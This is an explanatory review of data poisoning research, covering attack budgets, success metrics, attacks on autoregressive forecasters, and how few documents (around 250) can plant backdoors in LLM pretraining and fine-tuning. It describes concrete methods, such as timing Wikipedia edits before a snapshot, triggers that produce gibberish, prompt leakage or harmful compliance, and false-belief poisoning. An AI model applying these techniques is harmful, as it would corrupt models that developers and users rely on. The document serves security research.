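# Data poisoning of sequence and generative models: attacker budgets, controllable outputs, and what carries over to reward manipulation

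## What is a poisoning attack, and how is its size measured?

A data poisoning attack alters what a machine learning model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker may be able to do this without touching the finished model, by publishing web pages that a company will later collect as training text, getting hired by a contractor that writes example answers, or tampering with the scores that a system receives during training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Newer attacks target models that write text, draw images or forecast a time series. The harm and the attacker's effort are both harder to measure for these models than for a filter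 that outputs "spam" or "not spam".

### How the models learn

Language models and many forecasting models are autoregressive, meaning they build a sequence one item at a time, predicting each item from the ones before it. In text, an item is a token (a word or part of one). In a forecast, it might be the next hourly reading of an electricity meter. Training uses existing sequences, so each prediction can be compared with the correct next item. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that each prediction is followed by a small adjustment to the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output), which shrinks the gap between the predicted token and the real one.

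*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes this objective as an average log probability to maximise. With the sign turned round it is a loss to push down:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the training sequence and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token at probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum and a token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so surprising text moves the parameters more. *RLP* (2025) traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1951, and it is still the standard way to pretrain a language model. $L$ has no term for truth, authorship or intent, which matters to an attacker because a poisoned document contributes to the sum in the same way as a page of an encyclopedia.

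Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise this loss, but on different data. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) defines pretraining as training on a large general corpus, and supervised fine-tuning as continuing with the same objective on a target task. The data can also differ in quality. In NIST's outline, InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, was trained first on plentiful but poor internet text and then on a small set of ideal assistant answers. An attacker can try to poison pretraining data by publishing a web page, which anyone can do, but that page will be one among billions. A few dozen examples can make up a noticeable share of a fine-tuning set, but far fewer outsiders can add to it.

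Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs instead of a reference text. The model, acting as a policy (a rule for choosing outputs), produces an output, called a rollout. A scoring procedure assigns the rollout a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the simplest method that *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes, each whole output gets a reward of 0 or 1, and the trainer discards the outputs that got 0 and fine-tunes the model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a reward model trained on those comparisons assigns the rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and sets the reward. An attacker at this stage can change the rewards without changing any text.

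### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's goal

People also attack models after training. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input so that the model misreads it, for instance by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. This leaves the parameters unchanged. Poisoning happens earlier and changes the parameters, so its effect remains for every later user. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker alters: the labels alone, the inputs alone, or both, which includes wholly invented examples. An attack that leaves every label correct is called "clean-label". It is harder to spot and usually needs more poisoned data.

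*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others also use it when the attacker runs the whole training process and gives the victim a finished model. Asking how much an attacker must control makes little sense outside the narrower definition (extended, where needed, to rewards), because an attacker who runs the training controls everything.

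The crudest poisoning attacks aim to do general damage. In 2008, as NIST recounts, Nelson and colleagues trained spam filters on "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filters then flagged more legitimate mail as spam. Victims tend to notice this kind of damage because it shows up in routine performance checks. A targeted attack changes the model's output only on one or a few inputs that the attacker picked beforehand.

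A backdoor is a target behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. Gu and colleagues built an early one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and relabelling them. The classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's class. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is a naturally occurring topic or concept, so an ordinary user can set off the behaviour without knowing it. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the later inputs, which is a bit too strict for language models.

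These goals start to overlap in generative models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which amounts to general damage on demand. The target also need not be a fixed string. Fendley and colleagues separate concrete tasks, such as inserting a particular word, from "meta-tasks", where the attacker wants the whole output to have some property, such as containing an insult.

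### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the target behaviour appears when the attacker wants it. In a simplified version of the definition by Fendley and colleagues, take $m$ test inputs $x_j$, a trained model $M$, and a function $F$ that equals 1 if an output shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F\big(M(x_j)\big)$$

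For a backdoor, every $x_j$ carries the trigger. When the target is a property such as toxicity, $F$ may take values between 0 and 1. The "rate" is then an average intensity, so "rates" from different papers may not measure the same thing. Some behaviours need a different measure. Souly and colleagues tracked their gibberish backdoor by the rise in perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model) and counted a rise above 50 as success.

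The companion measure is accuracy on clean inputs, those without the trigger. A drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack, but often there is none. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, and found that clean accuracy stayed essentially constant as the number of poisoned examples increased. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have passed all of those adapters.

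A success rate also needs a baseline, which is how often the behaviour occurs without the trigger. In *ToxScreen* (2026), backdoors that make a model comply with requests it should refuse reached success rates of 72 to 82% on models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. But the same models complied on 23 to 45% of prompts without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for only part of the success rate. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports triggers that fired on at most 1.4% of prompts at its lower poison rates, against 0% without the trigger. That is a weak backdoor, though possibly a real one (each setting had only one training run). The same paper reports success both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts, and the second figure can be much higher for the same model.

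### The threat model

These figures are hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what an attacker can see, what and how much it can change, and what it wants. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples in any way, in either pretraining or supervised fine-tuning data. The attacker wants the attack to succeed often when the trigger is present, without changing the model's behaviour otherwise. They argue that this access is realistic for pretraining, since outsiders can edit the public web, but concede that its feasibility for fine-tuning has been studied less thoroughly.

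Access means which parts of the data the attacker can reach, and whether it can add, edit or remove data. Nearly all the literature concerns adding and editing, and Fendley and colleagues identify deletion as a gap. Timing is the stage at which the attacker inserts the poison. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists pretraining, instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers), RLHF and in-context learning. In-context learning fits the definition of poisoning only loosely, because learning from examples in a prompt does not change the model's parameters.

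Papers are vaguest about what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, and a black-box attacker as one who knows almost nothing. Gray-box covers the range between. Fendley and colleagues observe that many authors assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, and that some never say whether the attacker knows what the model is for. The labels also vary in meaning between papers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "white-box" for a malicious model builder, which describes the attacker's control more than its knowledge.

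That paper explains why earlier work mostly kept to poison rates of 5% or lower. Earlier work assumed an outside attacker, who must get past the model's builder and so can slip in only a little poisoned data. A malicious builder has no such limit and could poison the entire training set. A low budget in a paper may therefore be a finding about how little poison an attack needs, or it may only be a starting assumption.

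### Units of budget

Researchers state the budget, the limit on what the attacker may change, in at least five units:

- The poison count is the absolute number of training examples that the attacker controls.
- The poison rate is the attacker's share of the training data, usually a share of examples, sometimes of tokens.
- A token budget is the total length of the poisoned text. It matters because one document can be fifty times as long as another.
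- The size of a perturbation measures how far the attacker moves each example. NIST lists three common distances, which come from work on evasion: $\ell_0$ (how many entries, say pixels, changed), $\ell_2$ (the ordinary straight-line length of the change) and $\ell_\infty$ (the largest change to any one entry). Text has no good equivalent, since inserting the word "no" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence.
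- For altered rewards, the total change is $\sum_t |\tilde r_t - r_t|$, where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $\tilde r_t$ the one the learner receives. A total of 1,000 could be one huge alteration or a thousand small ones.

Going from one unit to another takes only arithmetic, but the impression it leaves can change completely. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Their smallest model has 600 million parameters and their largest 13 billion. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, the two corpora hold 12 billion and 260 billion tokens:

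$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\times 10^{9}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The calculation also works in reverse. Souly and colleagues mention an earlier pretraining attack that assumed a poisoning rate of 0.1%. With documents of the same length, that fixed rate gives the following document counts.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
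| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Rate of 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If the number of poisoned samples is constant, the poisoning rate is therefore about 22 times lower for the larger model. If the rate is constant, the attacker needs about 22 times more poisoned samples. Experiments are needed to determine whether the attack's effect on training depends on the count or the rate.

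In small fine-tuning sets, the poisoning rate can instead make a small attack look large. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, attack success first rose above the noise at 15 poisoned examples and passed 90% at 23. Those 15 examples were 2.7% of the data, which implies a set of roughly 550 examples. This is far fewer than the 250 poisoned documents in the 260-billion-token corpus, but the poisoning rate is some 17,000 times higher. The comparison is loose because one rate is a share of examples and the other is a share of tokens.

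### Why the literature speaks in percentages

Fendley and colleagues searched for papers from 2018 onward, kept 65, and recorded 34 traits of each. Their data-extraction form has an entry for the amount of poisoned data, marked "Reported as percentage", but none for a count. They also define an attack's efficiency in terms of the poison rate. The budgets they quote are also percentages: 0.145% of a dataset for 90% success when the attacker may falsify labels, 1.5% for the clean-label version of the same attack, 5% in one study of poisoned human feedback, and 1% in another. One exception is an attack on political slant that took 100 to 500 responses. Without the size of the dataset, readers can't convert 0.145% into the number of examples an attacker would have to write.

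Reporting an attack's size as a poison rate does little harm when everyone uses the same fixed dataset, because the number of poisoned examples and the rate rise together. But this also means that a curve of success against poison rate on a single dataset cannot show whether success depends on the number or the rate. Separating the two requires varying the amount of clean data independently of the number of poisoned examples.

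*SilentCall* (2026) did this for a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden call to an outside software tool. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, whatever the amount of benign data, and 750 was only borderline even when it made up 49% of the set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When the runs were grouped by poison rate, success showed no steady trend.

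The proportion of poisoned examples still affected concealment. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many benign as poisoned examples, 31 showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the behaviour tended to appear without the trigger too. The number of poisoned examples needed also varies by attack. For the adapter backdoor, 23 were enough, while several hundred were too few for the hidden tool call.

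## What can an attacker make a forecasting model predict?

A forecast is a list of numbers, so an attacker has far more outputs to aim for than with a spam filter. For the simplest forecasting models, it is possible to calculate exactly which outputs the attacker can get. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, did this for linear autoregressive models. A model of order $d$ predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last $d$ values:

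$$x_t = \theta_1 x_{t-1} + \theta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \theta_d x_{t-d}$$

To forecast further ahead, the model applies the formula again, using its own predictions as past values. The coefficients $\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker knows them. The attacker sees all $d$ past values and can then alter them. For example, a company might misreport its past sales to a buyer.

In the paper's running example, $d=2$ and the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.6. Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, which gives these forecasts:

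$$\begin{aligned}\text{Wednesday} &= 0.5\times 2 - 0.6\times 1 = 0.4\\ \text{Thursday} &= 0.5\times 0.4 - 0.6\times 2 = -1\\ \text{Friday} &= 0.5\times(-1) - 0.6\times 0.4 = -0.74\end{aligned}$$

Assuming that the attacker knows the coefficients is weaker than it sounds, because they can be worked out from the forecasts. Someone who sees the three forecasts and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that $d=2$ can treat the Thursday and Friday lines as two equations in two unknowns and solve for 0.5 and −0.6.

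### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let $t$ be the forecast the attacker wants, $\delta$ the list of alterations to the past values, and $\hat t_\delta$ the forecast that results. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \hat t_\delta - t\rVert_{\ell} + \lVert\delta\rVert_{e}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_{c}\le\beta$$

The first term is the distance from the target, usually a sum of squared errors in which some days can count more than others. The second is the effort the attack takes, and $\beta$ is the budget. The subscripts mark three ways of measuring size, which depend on the attacker's circumstances.

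Alfeld and colleagues consider three kinds of limit on the attacker. A per-step budget caps each alteration $\delta_i$ separately. Someone inflating a website's traffic with hijacked computers can add at most $\beta$ false visits a day and can't remove real ones, so $0\le\delta_i\le\beta$. A total budget caps the sum of the alterations. A gas trader with a store of size $\beta$ can use it to inflate past figures only until it runs out, so $\sum_i\delta_i\le\beta$ with every $\delta_i\ge 0$. A soft limit has no cap but adds a penalty for each change. A paper mill can mislead a forecast of electricity demand by running heaters or cutting production, but either one costs it money, which Alfeld and colleagues model as a quadratic function of $\delta$.

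All three are easy to solve because the forecast is linear in the past values, which makes the squared distance a convex function of $\delta$, so any local minimum is a global one. Standard software finds the best attack under either cap, and the soft version has a closed-form solution.

### Targets that no budget can reach

Suppose the attacker wants a forecast of 1 on both Wednesday and Thursday. Thursday's forecast will be $0.5\times1-0.6\times\text{Tuesday}$, so Tuesday's value must be about −0.83. Monday's value must then be about −2.36 to make Wednesday's forecast 1. With both values fixed, the attacker can't choose Friday's forecast, which will be $0.5\times1-0.6\times1=-0.1$.

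The same counting works for any order $d$. As long as $\theta_d$ isn't zero, $d$ altered inputs can set the first $d$ forecasts to any values, and the model's formula then determines the rest. The achievable set is the paper's term for all the forecasts that some choice of inputs can produce. In the example, it contains every triple whose third number is 0.5 times the second minus 0.6 times the first, which is a flat plane in three-dimensional space. A target of 1, 10, 10 is off the plane, because the first two values force Friday's forecast to be 4.4. With the three days weighted equally, the closest achievable forecasts are about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5, which require past values of about −15.2 and −20.5. The paper calls the remaining distance from the target the attacker's "disappointment".

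A budget further limits which forecasts an attacker can produce. If the attacker could change each day's value by at most 3, the forecast of 1, 1, −0.1 would also be out of reach, because it requires lowering Monday's value by 3.36. A large enough budget would make this forecast possible, but not the forecasts that are impossible even without a budget limit. Reinforcement learning has its own test for which policies an attacker can force by altering rewards.

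### How close the attacks came

For the synthetic experiments, Alfeld and colleagues drew four random models of order 5 and gave each one 1,000 random targets over a seven-day horizon. The attacker could move each past value by up to 1/3 in either direction. With only five inputs to control seven forecasts, the attacker could reach practically none of the targets exactly, and the researchers measured each attack against the best achievable forecast.

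They compared the optimal attack with two cruder ones. The random attack tried 100 sets of alterations and kept the best. The greedy attack altered the most recent value first, since it feeds directly into the most forecasts, and then worked backwards one value at a time. The optimal attack always does at least as well as the other two, so the comparison measures how much better it does. On these four models, the margin varied so much that they found it unclear whether the optimal attack gained much. In a second experiment, which ran one attack on each of 1,000 different models, the optimal attack was clearly better than both, and the greedy attack was only slightly better than the random one.

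The natural gas case used US prices from 2014, a fitted model of order 5 and a horizon of ten days. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike on days 5 and 10, and the other wanted it to dip on the same days. Both had a total budget of 0.1, could only raise past values, and cared more about those two days than the rest. The first attacker got both spikes and came very close to the best forecast the model could produce for that goal. The second got the dip on day 10 but largely failed on day 5. The model could have produced the day 5 dip, so the obstacle was the attacker's constraints.

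With a per-step budget and no ban on lowering values, the greedy attack on the gas model was close to optimal at every budget tested. A defender therefore can't rely much on the attacker lacking an optimiser, but there are better defences. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) calculated the forecaster's best countermeasure against a worst-case attacker, which cut the forecaster's loss by 78 to 97% in ten futures markets.

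### Attacks that change the model itself

Despite its title, the 2016 paper describes what is usually called an evasion attack, because the model is never retrained and its coefficients don't change. Once $d$ unaltered readings have arrived, the formula no longer uses the altered values, and the attack stops affecting the forecasts.

Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, did attack training, and they describe the 2016 work as a "deployment-time" attack. In their example, Bob is negotiating to buy Alice's company and fits an autoregressive model to its past quarterly profits. Alice "cooks the books", perhaps legally, by moving sales or large purchases between quarters so that Bob learns a model that predicts high profits.

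Attacking the training is harder because of the way Bob prepares the data. To fit a model of order 2, he cuts the series into examples, each with two quarters as inputs and the following quarter as the answer. The third quarter's profit is then the answer in one example and an input in the next two. Earlier attacks on linear regression altered only inputs or only answers, so they don't apply. Alice's problem also has two levels:

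$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ \tfrac12\big\lVert\theta^*(v+\delta)-\theta_{\text{target}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the true series, $\delta$ is the alteration, $\theta^*(v+\delta)$ is the model Bob fits to the altered series by least squares, and $\theta_{\text{target}}$ is the model Alice wants him to learn. Testing each candidate alteration requires refitting Bob's model. The paper derives how the fitted coefficients change when any value in the series changes slightly, and uses this to improve the alteration step by step, shrinking it to the allowed size whenever it grows too large.

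Changing the coefficients removes the limit that the achievable set imposed. With an unlimited budget, Alice could replace the whole series with one that follows her target model exactly, and least squares would recover that model. The forecast 1, 10, 10, out of reach before, is what a model with coefficients 0.5 and 5 predicts from past values of 0.01 and 1.9. (The same model predicts 55 for the day after, which ought to make Bob suspicious.)

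The experiments used 100 synthetic series of 100 values each and models of order 7. For the nearest group of target models, Alice's average loss was 0.393 with a budget of 0.25 and 0.294 with a budget of 2, so eight times the budget reduced the loss by only a quarter. Her loss almost doubled for targets 17% further away, which the authors could not explain. They also report that the smallest budget moved the model by 0.911 on average, but they calculated this by subtracting a loss from a distance, even though they define the loss as half the squared distance. The comparisons between budgets are therefore more reliable. The targets were random models, and no experiment tested whether Alice could obtain a particular profit forecast.

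*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses an autoregressive formula to generate image noise that stops an image classifier from learning anything useful. This method is unrelated to either kind of attack on forecasting models.

### Attacks spread over time

The attacker in the 2016 paper sees every past value before altering any of them. Someone tampering with a live sensor has to choose Monday's alteration before knowing Tuesday's reading, a case that paper left to future work. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) studies this case. Its attacker changes the thing being measured and not only the record of it, so an alteration affects both the forecast and the readings that follow.

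This makes the attack a control problem, much like steering a vehicle along a route without wasting fuel. In a simple form, the attacker chooses an alteration $u_t$ at each step to minimise

$$J=\sum_t\Big[(\hat y_t-g_t)^2+\lambda u_t^2\Big]$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the forecast made at step $t$, $g_t$ is the forecast the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the price of tampering. If the environment and the forecaster are both linear, a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) gives the optimal attack. It works backwards from the last step and produces a rule for calculating each alteration from the current state. For nonlinear systems, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

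Planning ahead can matter more than it did for the gas prices, because an attacker who looks only one step ahead can end up making larger and larger alterations. Suppose an attacker wants the two-coefficient forecaster from earlier to predict 1 every day, and sets each reading to whatever produces that forecast. Each reading must then be 2 plus 1.2 times the one before. Starting from 1, the readings go 3.2, 5.84, 9.01, 12.8, and pass 58 on the tenth day. An attacker who plans ahead could instead set the reading to −10 and keep it there. The first forecast would be −5.6, but every later one would be exactly 1.

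In Chen and Zhu's method, an attacker who doesn't know how the system behaves estimates a model of it from observations (system identification), then applies model predictive control to that model. They report that their attacks were effective in experiments.

*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attack, also works on live data, but it aims only to increase prediction error, which is easier than steering a forecast towards a chosen target. It attacks only when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. This raised the prediction error by up to 2.42 times while tampering with fewer than 10% of time steps.

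### Neural forecasters

Many forecasters are now neural networks, and nobody can simply write down their achievable sets. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the kind of attack studied in 2016 on six large forecasting models pretrained on data from many fields. The attacker altered the input while the models' parameters stayed frozen. The budget limited the share of time steps the attacker could change and the size of the change at each step.

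The attacker could flip a forecast's trend, rescale it or make it drift. Targets that changed the whole forecast were consistently easier to reach than targets that moved only a few steps. Linear models have a similar bias. Doubling every input doubles the whole forecast, so an attacker can always rescale it, but usually can't change a single day without changing others once the horizon exceeds $d$. It is an open question whether local changes are harder to make in networks for a related reason. Past a certain budget, targeted attacks stopped improving and sometimes overshot. The most recent inputs had the most influence, which is consistent with where the greedy attack starts.

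The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. One network's error rose nearly 50-fold on solar power data, while another's barely changed when attackers could only query the model. These averages include settings where the attacker could change every input step by as much as the series' variance, although the paper describes the perturbations as minimal.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, poisoned the training data of neural models that forecast many related series at once, such as traffic at different sensors. They inserted a short trigger into the series and overwrote the values after it with the pattern they wanted the model to forecast. On one traffic dataset, this backdoor reduced the average gap between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 35.6 to 17.5 across three models. Cleanly trained models had an error of 17.3 on real traffic, so the poisoned models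 forecast the attacker's pattern about as accurately as clean models forecast real traffic. The poisoned models' error on clean inputs rose only to 18.2. Random triggers reduced the gap to 22.0 on average, but did not reduce it for one of the three models.

Later backdoors extend this design. The backdoor in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) can place the pattern anywhere in the forecast, whereas the earlier attack placed it immediately after the trigger. *BadTime* (2025) targets longer forecasts, but its attacker also runs the training, so its results are weak evidence of what an attacker with access only to the data could do.

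Lin and colleagues set a budget of 3% of timestamps in 30% of the series, and report that the attack still worked with 1.5% of timestamps. The timestamp percentages count only the points where the attacker inserts something, and each insertion covers eleven time steps, four for the trigger and seven for the pattern. If no insertions overlap, an attacker with a 3% budget rewrites a third of the time steps in the affected series, or about a tenth of all the values in the dataset.

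## How many documents does it take to poison a language model in pretraining?

The forecasting backdoor involved rewriting a tenth of its dataset. A large language model's pretraining text may run to trillions of tokens, and an outsider can't rewrite a tenth of that, so an attack on pretraining has to work with a far smaller share.

### Getting text into the corpus

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues studied how much pretraining text an outsider could alter. One of their cases was Wikipedia, which nearly every pretraining corpus includes. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. An attacker who edits an article just before a snapshot gets the altered text into it, even if a volunteer reverses the edit an hour later. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. In *Persistent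 Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues combined that estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset through Wikipedia alone.

That ceiling depends heavily on the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. If an attacker could alter 6.5% of those, the poison rate would be about 0.004%, some sixty times lower. (The comparison is rough, because this share counts documents and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training.)

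Most of the remaining text comes from large crawls of the web. An attacker's page enters the training data only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites the computational propaganda study as evidence that planted content can get through realistic crawling pipelines. Zhang and colleagues expect filters to stop some kinds of poison more easily than others, though they did not test this. A filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, and a toxicity filter might catch harmful dialogues, but fluent English about printers would probably pass both.

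In the experiments below, the researchers added the poisoned documents directly to the training data. They therefore counted only documents that reached the model, and an attacker might have to publish many more.

### Four goals at 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with 0.1% of the training data. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million were poison. They then post-trained the models into assistants, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The poisoned documents looked like chats, but the attacker did not know which chat format the developer would later use.

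Two of the four goals were backdoors that survived post-training well. One made the model answer with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones. The other backdoor made the model repeat its own prompt, which can contain a company's confidential instructions. Poisoned models above 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models.

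One backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones, but the trigger still often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full training data, were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that safety training did not remove backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning.

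The remaining attack had no trigger and aimed to bias the model's answers for every user. The researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and chose an answer to promote for each (always the false one for the facts). They used 40 wordings of each question in the poison and kept 10 for testing. After post-training, the models leaned towards the attacker's answer on both products and facts. This is the most worrying of the four goals in one respect, since nobody has to get a trigger into a user's prompt. But the test of success was fairly lenient, because the model only had to assign the attacker's chosen sentence a higher probability than its opposite and did not have to write it.

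Only the gibberish attack was tested at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so these runs can't show whether the poison rate or the absolute amount of poisoned data matters.

### 250 documents in every corpus

Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They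 ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers tested each model by comparing its continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, well above the increase of 50 that counted as success. The attack failed with 100 documents, and the researchers did not test any number between 100 and 250. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar point in training, once they had seen the same number of poisoned documents.

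Their threshold roughly agrees with the earlier one when both are measured in tokens. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, so 100 contained about 168,000. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect at the lowest rate they tried, equivalent to 100,000 tokens, but their attack worked at 1 million. The agreement is loose because they measured success after post-training and used differently designed documents.

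Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from their larger corpora. If so, the amount of clean data may matter after all, and a small model trained on a very large corpus might need more poison. The runs on half and double the usual data are evidence against this, because they vary the corpus while keeping the model the same. But they cover only a fourfold range, compared with the more than twentyfold range across model sizes.

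### How the count varies

To test whether the result held for outputs other than gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training, with poison mixed in. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen. The poisoned models mostly stayed in English when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase instead of the trigger.

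How the poison was spread did matter somewhat. A model processes its training documents in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. When the researchers packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned documents to learn the behaviour. They suggest that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments, and packing the poison together gives fewer adjustments per document. With batches made entirely of poison, the attack worked well after four batches, or about 4,100 documents, whether early, midway or late in Pythia's training. Scattered web pages would rarely end up in the same batch, so the thinly spread case is closer to what an outside attacker could do.

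Souly and colleagues then repeated the comparison in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

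For Llama, they fitted a formula to the success rate, with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The exponent shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows, so $n$ soon has almost no effect. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. The count is near-constant in the sense that it rises extremely slowly with $n$. According to the paper, other formulas would fit the same points, so it would be unwise to use this one far outside the tested range.

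The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on training settings than on the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Success also depended on the order of the examples. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. With all of them at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and even 100 failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then.

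### Clean data that competes with the poison

A simple calculation suggests why most clean data made so little difference. Suppose $n_p$ poisoned documents teach the model one response to a situation, and $n_c$ clean documents teach it another. A model that simply matched these frequencies would give the attacker's response with probability

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}$$

No clean document contains an invented trigger, so $n_c$ is zero and the probability is 1 whatever the size of the corpus. A question about the lengths of two rivers is different because a larger corpus should have more accurate documents on it. If a corpus of 12 billion tokens has 10 such documents, a corpus of 260 billion should have about 220. The same 250 poisoned documents would then make up 96% of the relevant text in the smaller corpus and 53% in the larger.

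The formula oversimplifies real training, since it implies that one poisoned document would be enough for a new trigger. Still, it predicts that an attack on beliefs needs more documents as the corpus grows, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. Zhang and colleagues used only one corpus size, so their results don't test this prediction.

The fine-tuning runs are consistent with it. The Llama experiment used up to a hundred times more ordinary instructions, but these teach the model nothing about harmful requests. Only the harmful requests followed by refusals competed with the poison, and the researchers always used the same number of these as poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if refusals greatly outnumbered them.

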